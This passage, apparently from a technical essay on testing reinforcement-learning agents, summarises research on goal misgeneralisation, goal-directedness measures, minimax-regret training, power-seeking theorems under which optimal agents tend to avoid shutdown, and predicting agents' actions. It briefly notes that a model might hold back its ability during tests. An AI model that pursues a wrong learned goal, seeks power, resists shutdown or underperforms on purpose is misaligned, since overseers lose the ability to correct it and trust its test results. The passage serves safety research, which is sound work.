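Najar and colleagues tested METTA on a maze with a reward only at the goal. METTA visited 45% of the maze on average, while two earlier methods based on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, visited 25% and 33%. METTA needed about 195 steps per attempt, while the earlier methods needed 427 and 373. It also succeeded more than half the time on robot-arm tasks from families not used in training.

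Switching off the step-by-step updates sharply reduced performance in the maze but made almost no difference on a set of robot-arm tasks where the agent could see the goal. On a pushing task with a hidden goal, the agent without updates started much lower and still hadn't caught up after 25 attempts. Fast memory therefore seems to matter most when the agent has to discover something during the attempt.

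These experiments also kept the task fixed within each series of attempts, and the researchers leave changing conditions to future work. The stored summaries have no order, which could be a problem for the robot. If five show the door opening and one shows it jammed, it needs to know which came last. A simpler version of METTA keeps a running average that favours recent attempts, but this brings back the trade-off between reacting too slowly and overreacting.

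### Exploration without a bonus

The robot that tests the lock on its first visit does so only because the information raises its later rewards. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) claims more generally that an agent trained only to maximise reward will explore if its environment repeats, it has a memory, and its training connects early actions to later rewards.

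The agent was a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained on two problems. In the first, the agent repeatedly chooses among three slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. In the second, it crosses a grid with holes in it. The same machines or grid stay in place for an average of $n$ rounds before new ones replace them. A score of 0 means the agent did as well as random choice, and 1 means as well as an agent that knew the answer from the start.

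On the slot machines with $n = 30$, the agent scored 0.70. Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method that acts on random draws from its beliefs about each machine, scored 0.61. When the machines changed once per round on average, the agent's score fell to 0.04, indistinguishable from chance. Cutting its memory to 32 tokens lowered the score to −0.05. The agent therefore seems to need both repetition and memory, at least in these problems.

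The evidence for the third condition was weaker. When training ignored all later rounds, the agent still explored the slot machines about as well as before, but its score on the grid fell from 0.67 to 0.41. The continued exploration is surprising because a robot that perfectly maximised the reward of its first visit would never test the lock. Rentschler and Roberts hypothesise that the network's value estimates vary almost randomly with the exact contents of its memory, which has an effect similar to Thompson sampling. They haven't shown that this is the cause.

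The title also claims more than the experiment supports. All the training data came from random actions, and before each test the researchers filled the agent's memory with more of them. The agent received no exploration bonus, but these random actions had already supplied much of the exploration. On the grid, the agent never found the goal in some runs and wasted time walking into walls in others. A designer could reasonably try memory and repeated tasks before adding a bonus, but I wouldn't remove random exploration from training based on this result.

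### How to test an adaptive agent

A useful test changes one condition at a time. If the tester jams the door and moves the room on the same day and the robot gets lost, the tester can't tell which change it failed to notice. The robot should first run in stable conditions until its performance levels off. The tester then jams the door, leaves everything else alone and records what happens on each trip.

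Recovery time is the number of trips before performance comes close to the best possible under the new conditions. Here that best is the detour's 0.31, since no robot can get 0.53 with the door jammed. The tester should also repair the lock later and measure how long the robot takes to start using the door again. A robot might pass the first test and fail the second because it never retries the door.

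Measuring false switches requires a separate run in which the lock sticks now and then but nothing has permanently changed. The run needs enough trips to reveal occasional mistakes. A robot that wrongly abandons the door on 5% of trips has a 36% chance of making 20 trips without a mistake, and it takes 59 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. Recovery time and false switches should be reported together because a designer can easily improve either by making the other worse, as the table of learning rates showed.

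The tester can find out which part of the agent is adapting by repeating the run with the memory erased between trips, and again with the weights frozen. If erasing the memory stops the recovery, the adaptation depended on the memory. Najar and colleagues' experiment with the updates switched off works on the same principle.

Finally, the tester has to check that the objective stayed fixed. Confirming that nobody has changed the reward code or the instructions is necessary but not enough, because the policy may have learned a different goal. The tester can also give the robot choices that the jammed lock doesn't affect, both before the change and after the robot has recovered, keeping the memory and weights it has at that point. For example, the robot could choose between two open corridors, one leading to the room and the other to a spare key. The jammed lock gives it no reason to switch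 from the room to the key in this test, so if it does switch, something besides its estimate of the door has changed.

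## Testing which goal the agent has learned

Giving the robot a choice between the room and a spare key shows whether its goal has changed since training. But the robot may have learned the wrong goal during training, like the one that learned to go through the locked door instead of to the room.

### The coin and the keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported the first experiments designed to show this failure. They originally called it "objective robustness failure" and later took the name goal misgeneralisation from Rohin Shah. The name doesn't cover a robot that bumps into walls in a new building, because that robot has lost its skill. An agent that misgeneralises its goal scores low on the written reward, unlike one that hacks its reward.

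Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The researchers trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and in every one the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random, reachable place. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

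The agent might have learned either to go right or to go to the wall. To find out which, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time, which fits "go right". But the critic, a second network used in training to estimate values, gave its highest values just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The agent had therefore learned two different wrong goals, and an engineer who looked only at the value estimates would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

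In the keys-and-chests experiment, an agent in a maze earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. In the test, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

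Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn such substitutes because these are easier to learn than the intended goal. An agent that collects keys gets frequent signs of progress, while chests come later and less often. They also name two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce real skill, and some other target must correlate with the reward during training. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, but meeting them doesn't guarantee the failure.

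Sometimes training doesn't even establish which goal is right. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Training had rewarded "yellow" and "line" equally, so only the designer could say which mattered.

### Why good training scores can't settle it

Suppose a tester has two hypotheses about the robot. "Wants the room" means that the goal of reaching the room predicts its choices best, and "wants keys" means the same for collecting keys. Each time the robot acts, Bayes' rule updates the odds between them:

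$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{act} \mid \text{wants keys})}{P(\text{act} \mid \text{wants the room})}$$

If every key in training opens a door on the way to the room, both hypotheses predict that the robot will pick up the key with the same probability, say 95%. The fraction is then 0.95/0.95 = 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, so even a thousand successful runs don't help the tester work out which goal the robot has learned.

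Now suppose the door is open and the key is in a side corridor. If the robot's goal is to reach the room, it should take the key only by mistake, say 5% of the time. If its goal is to collect keys, it should take the key 95% of the time. One run in which the robot takes the key multiplies the odds that its goal is to collect keys by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and one run in which it leaves the key divides them by 19.

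| Initial probability of "wants keys" | After 1,000 training successes | After one useless key | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 16% | 78% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 68% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% | 99.7% | 99.99% |

Even a tester who was 99% sure that the robot wanted the room should therefore change their mind after two pick-ups. Without the 5% allowance for mistakes, a single slip would rule out "wants the room".

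The table also assumes that each run provides independent evidence. If the robot always makes the same choice in the same situation, running it again in the same building adds no new evidence. The tester needs buildings with different layouts and different key positions.

### How to build a test

The tester first lists rival goals that would have earned a high reward in training. For this robot, the list might include reaching the room, collecting keys, going through doors and heading for the far end of the building. The tester then builds situations in which these goals lead to different actions.

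Some situations separate the goals much better than others. Suppose two routes to the room are equally short and a useless key lies on one of them. A robot whose goal is the room should take that route about half the time, so a pick-up multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. It would take five such pick-ups in a row to match the evidence from one pick-up in the side corridor. The side corridor is a better test because fetching the key there lengthens the route to the room. If the key adds two steps to a seven-step route, the value of reaching the room falls from 0.53 to $0.9^8 = 0.43$.

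The tester also has to rule out a lack of skill. Suppose the robot gets through the side corridor only 60% of the time when it tries. "Wants keys" then predicts a pick-up in 57% of runs, and "wants the room" predicts one in 3%. A pick-up still multiplies the odds that the robot wants keys by 19, but leaving the key divides them by only $0.97/0.43 = 2.3$, because the robot may have tried and failed. Lack of skill therefore mainly weakens the evidence from what the robot doesn't do. To rule it out, the tester can run the same layout with the door locked, so that the robot needs the key, and check that it can get it.

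Finally, the tester repeats the runs and compares the whole pattern with each hypothesis. If no hypothesis fits, the list of goals was incomplete.

### A language model and a useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model received an entire small grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square named in its instructions.

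The researchers first mirrored and rotated the grids and swapped the start with the goal. None of this made a significant difference to performance, which counts against a simple rival such as "go right". They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in 100% of runs, so it had the necessary skill. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It made few mistakes overall, but 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. (Some random mistakes would also go towards the key, so the pull is weaker than 75% suggests.)

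When two paths were equally short, the model took the key in 67% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference might take it in half. The model reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key present and 76% without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

The 17% is a good example of why a tester should check more than the odds. In 100 runs with 17 pick-ups, the 83 runs without one would move the odds overwhelmingly from "wants keys" to "wants the room". But if the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing 17 or more pick-ups would be only about one in 100,000, so neither hypothesis fits. A better hypothesis is that the model pursues the goal square but is also drawn to keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest this may come from its training text, in which keys often mean progress in a game.

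They also looked inside the model with probes, which are small networks that learn to read particular information from a larger network's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, a probe correctly identified about 70% of the squares as wall, open floor, goal or agent. On average, it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, even on a 15-by-15 grid, but it was less accurate about walls. A simpler, linear probe did much worse.

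This rough map may explain some of the mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average would have been right on the map recovered by the probe. A model that misjudges where the goal is can still be trying to reach it. But the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the recovered map overall (about 87% against 82.5%), and some mistakes would fit an inaccurate map by chance.

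Another probe tried to recover the model's next ten moves. After the model had reasoned, it predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 42% before reasoning and 25% for random guessing. For the next five moves together, the best result was only 7%, from activity before reasoning, although random guessing would achieve just 0.1%. Reasoning therefore seems to make the next move clearer and the longer plan harder to read. (The next section describes probes of plans in agents that play Sokoban.)

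None of this proves that the model uses the maps and plans. Changing the activity in a single layer at the probed points did not affect the model's behaviour. The researchers had to change all the layers at once to affect it.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

So far the tester has compared a few goals by hand. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for how well a given goal explains an agent's behaviour. The score builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour.

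A goal has to make predictions before it can have a score. The method imagines an agent that pursues the goal with some level of competence but is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, it takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(a|s) = \frac{e^{\beta U(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(s,a')}}$$

where $U(s,a)$ is how much the action achieves for the goal. The number $\beta$ measures competence. At 0 the agent chooses at random, and at very high values it almost always takes the best action. For a task with several steps, a softened form of the value $Q(s,a)$ replaces $U$ to take account of later choices.

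Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is the improvement in prediction over random guessing, using whichever $\beta$ predicts best:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(A_t|S_t) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of available actions. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. Reaching the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best $\beta$ is $\log 2$, which makes the imagined mouse also choose correctly 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 = -0.50$, while random guessing gives $\log 0.5 = -0.69$. The MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random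 scores 0.

The same calculation works for the robot. Suppose it stands at a junction, and in training the key is always on the same side as the room. A robot that always goes to that side scores 0.69 for both the room and the key. The tester then places the key independently of the room, so they are on the same side only half the time. If the robot keeps going to the room, its score for the room stays at 0.69 and its score for the key drops to 0.

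Always placing the key on the side opposite the room would be a mistake. The robot would then avoid the key every time, and its score for the key would again be 0.69, because MEG gives perfect avoidance the same goal-directedness score as perfect pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative when the agent does worse than chance.

Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the MEG score, and the score is zero for any outcome the agent can't affect. If the goal is unknown, a program can search many possible goals for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG with both known and unknown goals on a small grid with a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, the score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target area from one square to four, the score for the true goal also fell, because success at an easy task is weaker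 evidence that the agent is trying. The search for an unknown goal still found a high score, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, which a narrower goal explained well.

That last result shows why a high score doesn't identify the designer's goal. A related theorem in the paper shows that if the robot's early moves can affect whether it reaches the room only by affecting whether it achieves the sub-goal of getting the key, those moves score at least as high for the key as for the room. The score also depends on which outcomes the tester measures. Calculating it requires running other policies in the same environment, which may be impractical for large systems.

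### Comparing performance with skill

A low MEG can mean that the agent isn't pursuing the goal or that it isn't good at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how much of its skill an agent uses. Their measure is

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual return} - \text{random return}}{\text{return its skills would allow} - \text{random return}}$$

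A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its skills, and 0 means it does no better than chance. An agent with poor skills can still score 1 if it does as well as those skills permit.

Suppose the robot can fetch the key in 90% of runs when that is its only task, and can get from the key to the room in 90% of runs when it starts with the key. If the two are independent, it should be able to complete the whole route in 81% of runs. A robot that acts at random almost never succeeds. If the trained robot succeeds in 60% of runs, counting each success as 1, its score is about 60/81 = 0.74.

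Everitt and colleagues applied this to language models that stacked simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, using a tool with random errors of about 10%. The researchers first tested how accurately each model estimated the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it were equally accurate in the full task. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, and carrying out the plan despite distractions and random changes to the model's actions.

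They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their skills. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built its towers without taking any. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower, but it did no better than the others when it also had to plan the tower, so its goal-directedness score was lower.

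Encouragement in the prompt improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's results on the measuring task, but they remained well below what its skills allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the score measures something general about the models. But all the tasks involved blocks, and the models are now old. The researchers also left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies.

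The measure assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small tasks. If it holds back there too, its skills look worse than they are and its score comes out too high. A low score can also have more than one cause. The robot might lose a quarter of its possible successes because it gives up early, or because it goes looking for spare keys. The tester still has to compare rival goals to find out which.

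### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour, and more than one reward always fits. Langosco and colleagues use Amin and Singh's (2016) distinction between a harmless form of this ambiguity and a serious one.

The harmless form arises when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A reward of 1 for reaching the room and a reward of 2 for reaching it make the same actions optimal in every state. Adding potential-based shaping to either reward doesn't change those actions. No experiment can distinguish these rewards, but predicting the robot's behavior doesn't require distinguishing them.

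The ambiguity is serious when two rewards match in every situation the tester has tried but would differ in another. For example, "reach the room" and "reach the room with the blue carpet" lead to the same behaviour if the same room has the blue carpet in every test. New tests, such as one with the carpet changed, can tell such rewards apart. Arghal and colleagues note that a tester who could design any environment could in principle identify the goal, provided that the agent acts optimally, sees everything and generalises perfectly. A language-model agent is unlikely to meet these conditions. In practice, the tester can rule out the alternative goals they think of, but there will always be others.

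An extreme version of the objection is that any behaviour maximises some reward. A robot that spins on the spot is perfectly goal-directed if the goal is to spin. MacDermott and colleagues reply that the tester should measure goals over outcomes, such as where the robot ends up, not actions. Another option is to penalise complicated goals.

Xu and Rivera (2024) offer a different answer in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They generate random reward functions, find good policies for them, and estimate how much more likely the agent's policy is to appear among these than among random policies. In one version, they use reward functions that give reward in only a few states, because an agent has to look far ahead to do well on them. A spinning robot would probably score low, since few such reward functions make spinning the best policy.

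### Is the goal only in the observer's description?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure can objectively settle whether an agent has a goal. If we attribute goals because they help us predict behavior, as Dennett proposed, then a goal-directedness score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property inside it.

One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after this piece, any piece, or anything that stops its hunger. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. We can always add another condition to a goal, and the behaviour seen so far may fit the goal with or without it. They also point out that most measures treat the agent as alone in its environment, whereas real agents respond to people and to each other. If two mice are after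 the same cheese, what each should do depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become too large.

Looking inside the agent may not show which goal it has learned, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights, but it did no better than chance.

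This experiment is weak evidence against probes in general, because its classifier had to compare the raw weights of many separate networks. Arghal and colleagues could read the approximate position of the goal square from the activity of a single network. But their result doesn't quite answer the objection. A model could represent the square's position just because its input describes the grid, without trying to reach the square.

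The objection seems to do little damage to prediction. The tester only needs to choose between "any cheese" and "this piece of cheese" when they predict different actions, and can then swap the cheese and watch what the agent does. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. They recommend watching agents in realistic simulations, which the tester could also do.

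The objection applies more strongly to claims that an agent has no goal of a certain kind. A robot that follows the cleaning cart could score low for every room and key on the tester's list. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a low MEG shows a lack of evidence for a goal, not that the goal is absent.

### Training on the levels with the greatest regret

If a test shows that the agent has learned the wrong goal, the obvious remedy is to add similar situations to its training. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. But small variations may not be enough. In one of the mazes, the cheese was originally always in the top right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues varied its position within a region around that corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

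Designers often don't know which situations to add. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a way to find them automatically, using regret. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the difference between the best possible return there and the policy's own return:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

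Suppose that in one training building out of 1,000, the locked door leads to a cupboard and the room is seven steps away down an open corridor. A robot that always fetches the key and goes through the door gets a return of 0 in that building instead of 0.53. Averaged over all the buildings, it loses only 0.00053. Training that stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible could easily leave this robot's behavior unchanged.

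Minimax-regret training adds a second program, the adversary, which chooses the levels where the current policy has the most regret. The adversary would keep sending this robot to buildings with the cupboard, where the robot loses 0.53 each time. The robot could then reduce its regret only by learning to go to the room.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about ordinary training and another about training with minimax regret. In the first, levels where the two goals conflict make up a share $\alpha$ of training, which stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\alpha$ is no greater than $\varepsilon$, a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal after deployment can still count as a success in training. With minimax regret, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best solution is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on every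 mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen.

The second result holds because a policy that acts perfectly in every level has zero regret everywhere, so the best solution has a maximum regret of zero. A policy within 0.01 of that solution therefore loses at most 0.01 in any level, however rare that level was in training. This version of the result assumes that the policy can see which level it is in. The result also requires an adversary that can find the worst levels and a reward that is correct in them, but designers are most likely to overlook mistakes in the reward for rare situations.

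The researchers tested the idea in three simulated mazes. In the first, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner, and in the second, the cheese was usually on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. The researchers varied the share of conflicting levels in the underlying training set from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

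With ordinary training, the agent learned the wrong goal in the first and third mazes unless the share was around 10%. On the dish task, 1% was enough, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. The regret-based methods usually did better. In the first maze, the agent learned the right goal under all of them with a share of 1%, and under some with less.

The practical methods fall short of the theorem because their adversaries are imperfect. One method stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them again, so it can't use a conflicting level until it has encountered one. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a conflicting one, so no method could learn from conflicts if the training set contained none. When the researchers allowed such changes, ACCEL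 could prevent the failure even when the training set contained no conflicting levels.

Estimating regret is also difficult, because the program usually doesn't know the best possible return. In practice, it subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return the agent has achieved there. Suppose a level has three chests, but the agent spends so long collecting keys that it has never opened more than one. If it now opens one every time, its estimated regret is zero, although its true regret is two chests (ignoring discounting). The adversary then has no incentive to choose that level again.

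This kind of error undermined the method on keys and chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers calculated the best possible return exactly, ACCEL performed well in all three mazes at every nonzero share they tested. A designer who already knows some conflicting levels can check for the problem by counting how often the adversary chooses them. The adversary chose them more often than chance in the other experiments, but not on keys and chests with estimated regret.

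## Predicting what the agent will do in a new situation

Suppose the evidence from tests strongly favours the room as the robot's goal. The operator wants to move the robot to a new building and predict what it will do there. The operator could work out which actions would best achieve the goal, read the robot's plan, if it has one, from its internal activity, or run a copy of the robot in a simulated building and watch. These methods need different information and fail in different ways.

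### Predicting from the goal

To predict the agent's route from its goal, the observer searches a map of the new building for the route with the highest value, as a planning robot would.

| Change to the building | Door route | Detour | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 steps, 0.53 | 12 steps, 0.31 | Fetches the key and uses the door |
| Someone removes the key | Impossible | 12 steps, 0.31 | Takes the detour |
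| A new passage shortens the detour | 7 steps, 0.53 | 6 steps, 0.59 | Ignores the key and takes the detour |
| The key is farther away | 13 steps, 0.28 | 12 steps, 0.31 | Ignores the key and takes the detour |
| Someone removes the key and walls off the detour | Impossible | Impossible | None |

In every row but the last, the robot ends up in the room, although its route changes. Knowing the robot's goal therefore lets us predict its destination better than its route. In the last row, every action is worth zero, so knowing the goal doesn't help us predict what the robot will do. It might wander, push at the door or stand still, depending on habits it learned in training.

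Routes are also hard to predict because several may be equally good. If the room is four squares east and three squares north across an open floor, there are 35 shortest paths. An observer who knows the goal can be sure of the destination but still have only a 1 in 35 chance of guessing the path.

When a route is risky, the robot's choice also depends on its discount factor, even though the goal is the same and it reaches the room either way. Suppose the lock works 60% of the time, and a robot that finds it jammed has to go back and take the detour, arriving after 23 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the door is worth $0.6 \times 0.53 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.36$ and the detour 0.31, so the robot tries the door. With a factor of 0.99, trying the door is worth 0.89 and the detour 0.90, so the robot takes the detour.

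If a route is blocked, we can predict from the robot's goal that it will switch to another. An operator who locks a door to keep the robot out of a room should expect it to use any other way in, however long, because arriving late is still worth more than never arriving. The robot would stay put only if the penalties along every remaining route outweighed the value of arriving. With a penalty of 0.05 per step, for example, the door route would be worth 0.27 and the detour −0.05, so the robot would not take the detour if the door were locked. How soon the robot switches routes depends on how quickly its estimates change, which can take several failed trips.

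### Sub-goals that suit many goals

Getting the key is an instrumental sub-goal because the robot pursues it only to help with something else. The robot can quickly drop such a sub-goal, as it does when the detour gets shorter. Other instrumental sub-goals are more stable because they help with many goals. A robot needs a charged battery whether it is heading for the room, delivering supplies or feeding cats, so an observer who doesn't know its final goal can still expect it to recharge.

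In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. This idea is called instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of it for one such means, keeping options open.

Suppose the robot stands at a junction. One direction leads to a switch that turns it off for good, and the other leads to a hall with two rooms, either of which it can stay in forever. The run never ends, so only the reward per step in the robot's final state matters. If the three final states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order, there are six possible assignments. Being off has the highest reward in two of them and one of the rooms has it in the other four, so going into the hall is optimal for most assignments.

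In the theorem, "most reward functions" is defined by listing every way of reassigning a given reward function's rewards to the states and counting how many of these assignments favour each action. Whenever being off is best, swapping its reward with the first room's makes that room best. Each assignment that favours the switch can therefore be paired with its own assignment that favours the hall, so at least as many assignments favour the hall as the switch, whatever the rewards are.

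Turner and colleagues prove one version that holds for any discount factor, provided the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures available after the other. They prove another for agents that maximise average reward over an endless run. Such agents tend to end up where they can choose from more final states, so they tend to avoid being shut down, which leaves only one final state. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them are very different from the game's own score.

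They also define power as the average reward per step that an agent could obtain from a state if it knew its reward function and acted optimally. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has been switched off gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there gets 2/3, and one that can choose from nine states gets 9/10.

The result has limits. An agent that tends not to stay in a spot may still pass through it. Turner and colleagues also give an example where gaining power is an unnecessary detour for most reward functions.

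### Does the theorem apply to trained agents?

The theorem assumes a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and an optimal policy. It also gives every reassignment of the rewards equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments and that designers try to choose a good reward. They expect the main conclusions to carry over, but they haven't proved this. Their suggestion that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others is also a conjecture.

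The assumption that the robot acts optimally is probably the smaller problem. Suppose the robot accepts any final state worth at least 2 and picks among those at random. In four of the six assignments, the acceptable states are being off and one room, so the robot turns itself off half the time. In the other two, it never does. The robot is therefore still at least as likely to enter the hall as to turn itself off under every assignment.

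A more serious problem is that designers choose an agent's reward rather than drawing it at random, and, as Turner himself later argued, the agent need not adopt that reward as a goal. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent maximises its own values, not the reassigned versions of them. If the robot values being off at 3 and the rooms at 2 and 1, it will turn itself off, and the four assignments that favour the hall don't affect what it does. Those assignments could matter if slightly different training might easily have produced one of them, but the theorem gives no evidence about that.

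Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the robot could stay in any of eight dreams or either of two rooms, Dreamland would contain the best final state in 80% of assignments. By the same counting argument, most agents should choose Dreamland, which would give designers an easy way to make them harmless. But if a sensible agent would treat the eight dreams much like being switched off, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour in the original case too.

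Another objection is that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with several objectives may likewise reject a useful means if it would set back another objective too much.

The theorem seems most useful to an observer who knows almost nothing about the agent's goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) represents this ignorance with a "random agent", whose goals are drawn at random. Once tests have identified the goal, calculating directly from that goal is better. A robot whose goal is to reach the room loses a value of 0.53 if it is switched off at the start, so it has a reason to avoid the switch until it arrives and the run ends.

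### Reading plans and running simulations

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared the other two methods in Sokoban. The paper's version has four boxes and four targets. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

The researchers trained four agents. MuZero learns a world model and searches through possible futures in it before each move. Thinker also learns a world model, but it has to learn how to plan with that model. DRC has no explicit world model or planning program, although it plays as if it planned ahead. IMPALA has neither and shows no sign of planning. For each agent, the researchers recorded up to 50,000 steps of play and trained a separate network, the predictor, to forecast the agent's next five actions. A forecast counted as correct only if all five were right.

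Given only the current board and action, the predictor got all five of MuZero's moves right 40% of the time. When it was also given the sequence of moves that MuZero had explored most, its accuracy rose to 87%. If errors on the five moves were independent, this would correspond to a rise from 83% to 97% for each move. This plan isn't a perfect guide because MuZero searches again before every move and can change its plan. Thinker's plans helped about as much. For DRC and IMPALA, which have no explicit plan, the predictor was given the activity inside the network, which improved its accuracy only moderately.

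The researchers also painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The internal activity of DRC and IMPALA didn't help, probably because these agents didn't need to track the square. An operator trying to predict whether a robot will cross a freshly painted floor could have the same difficulty if paint never affected the robot's reward. Predictions were better for the explicit planners because the researchers had trained their world models to predict the whole board, including details that didn't affect reward.

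For the simulation method, Chung and colleagues ran DRC and IMPALA for five steps in a learned copy of the game and gave the result to the predictor. This worked even better than reading the explicit planners' plans, because the copy was almost perfect. With an exact copy and a deterministic policy, the simulation alone would give the correct prediction.

They then made an accurate copy harder to learn in three ways:

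- They used a much smaller model, which sometimes pushed a box through a wall and lost track of the blue square.
- They cancelled a quarter of the agent's moves at random, so that all five moves took effect only 24% of the time.
- They displayed the player up to one step away from its true position.

Predictions of the next five actions generally lost less accuracy when they were based on the planners' plans than when they were based on simulations. Errors in the model don't necessarily change a plan, as long as the model still ranks the moves correctly. A simulated agent may end up in states that it never met in training, where it behaves differently from the real agent. For predictions about the blue square, neither method was consistently more reliable.

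The study covers one game and four training methods, and its predictions reach only five steps ahead, which may be too few for an operator to react. Even a good predictor can raise many false alarms if the event is rare. For example, if an agent is about to do something dangerous at one moment in 1,000, and the predictor catches 90% of these moments but also flags 2% of the harmless ones, only about 4% of its alarms will be real.

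### Plans in an agent without a planner

DRC's behaviour suggested that it had learned to plan without an explicit planning program. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plans and then changed them.

The researchers guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square. For each square, they trained simple linear probes to predict, from the network's activity, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible result for each. Each probe used only the activity at the matching position in the network, but it did far better than a probe given the actual board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected paths that led the boxes to targets.

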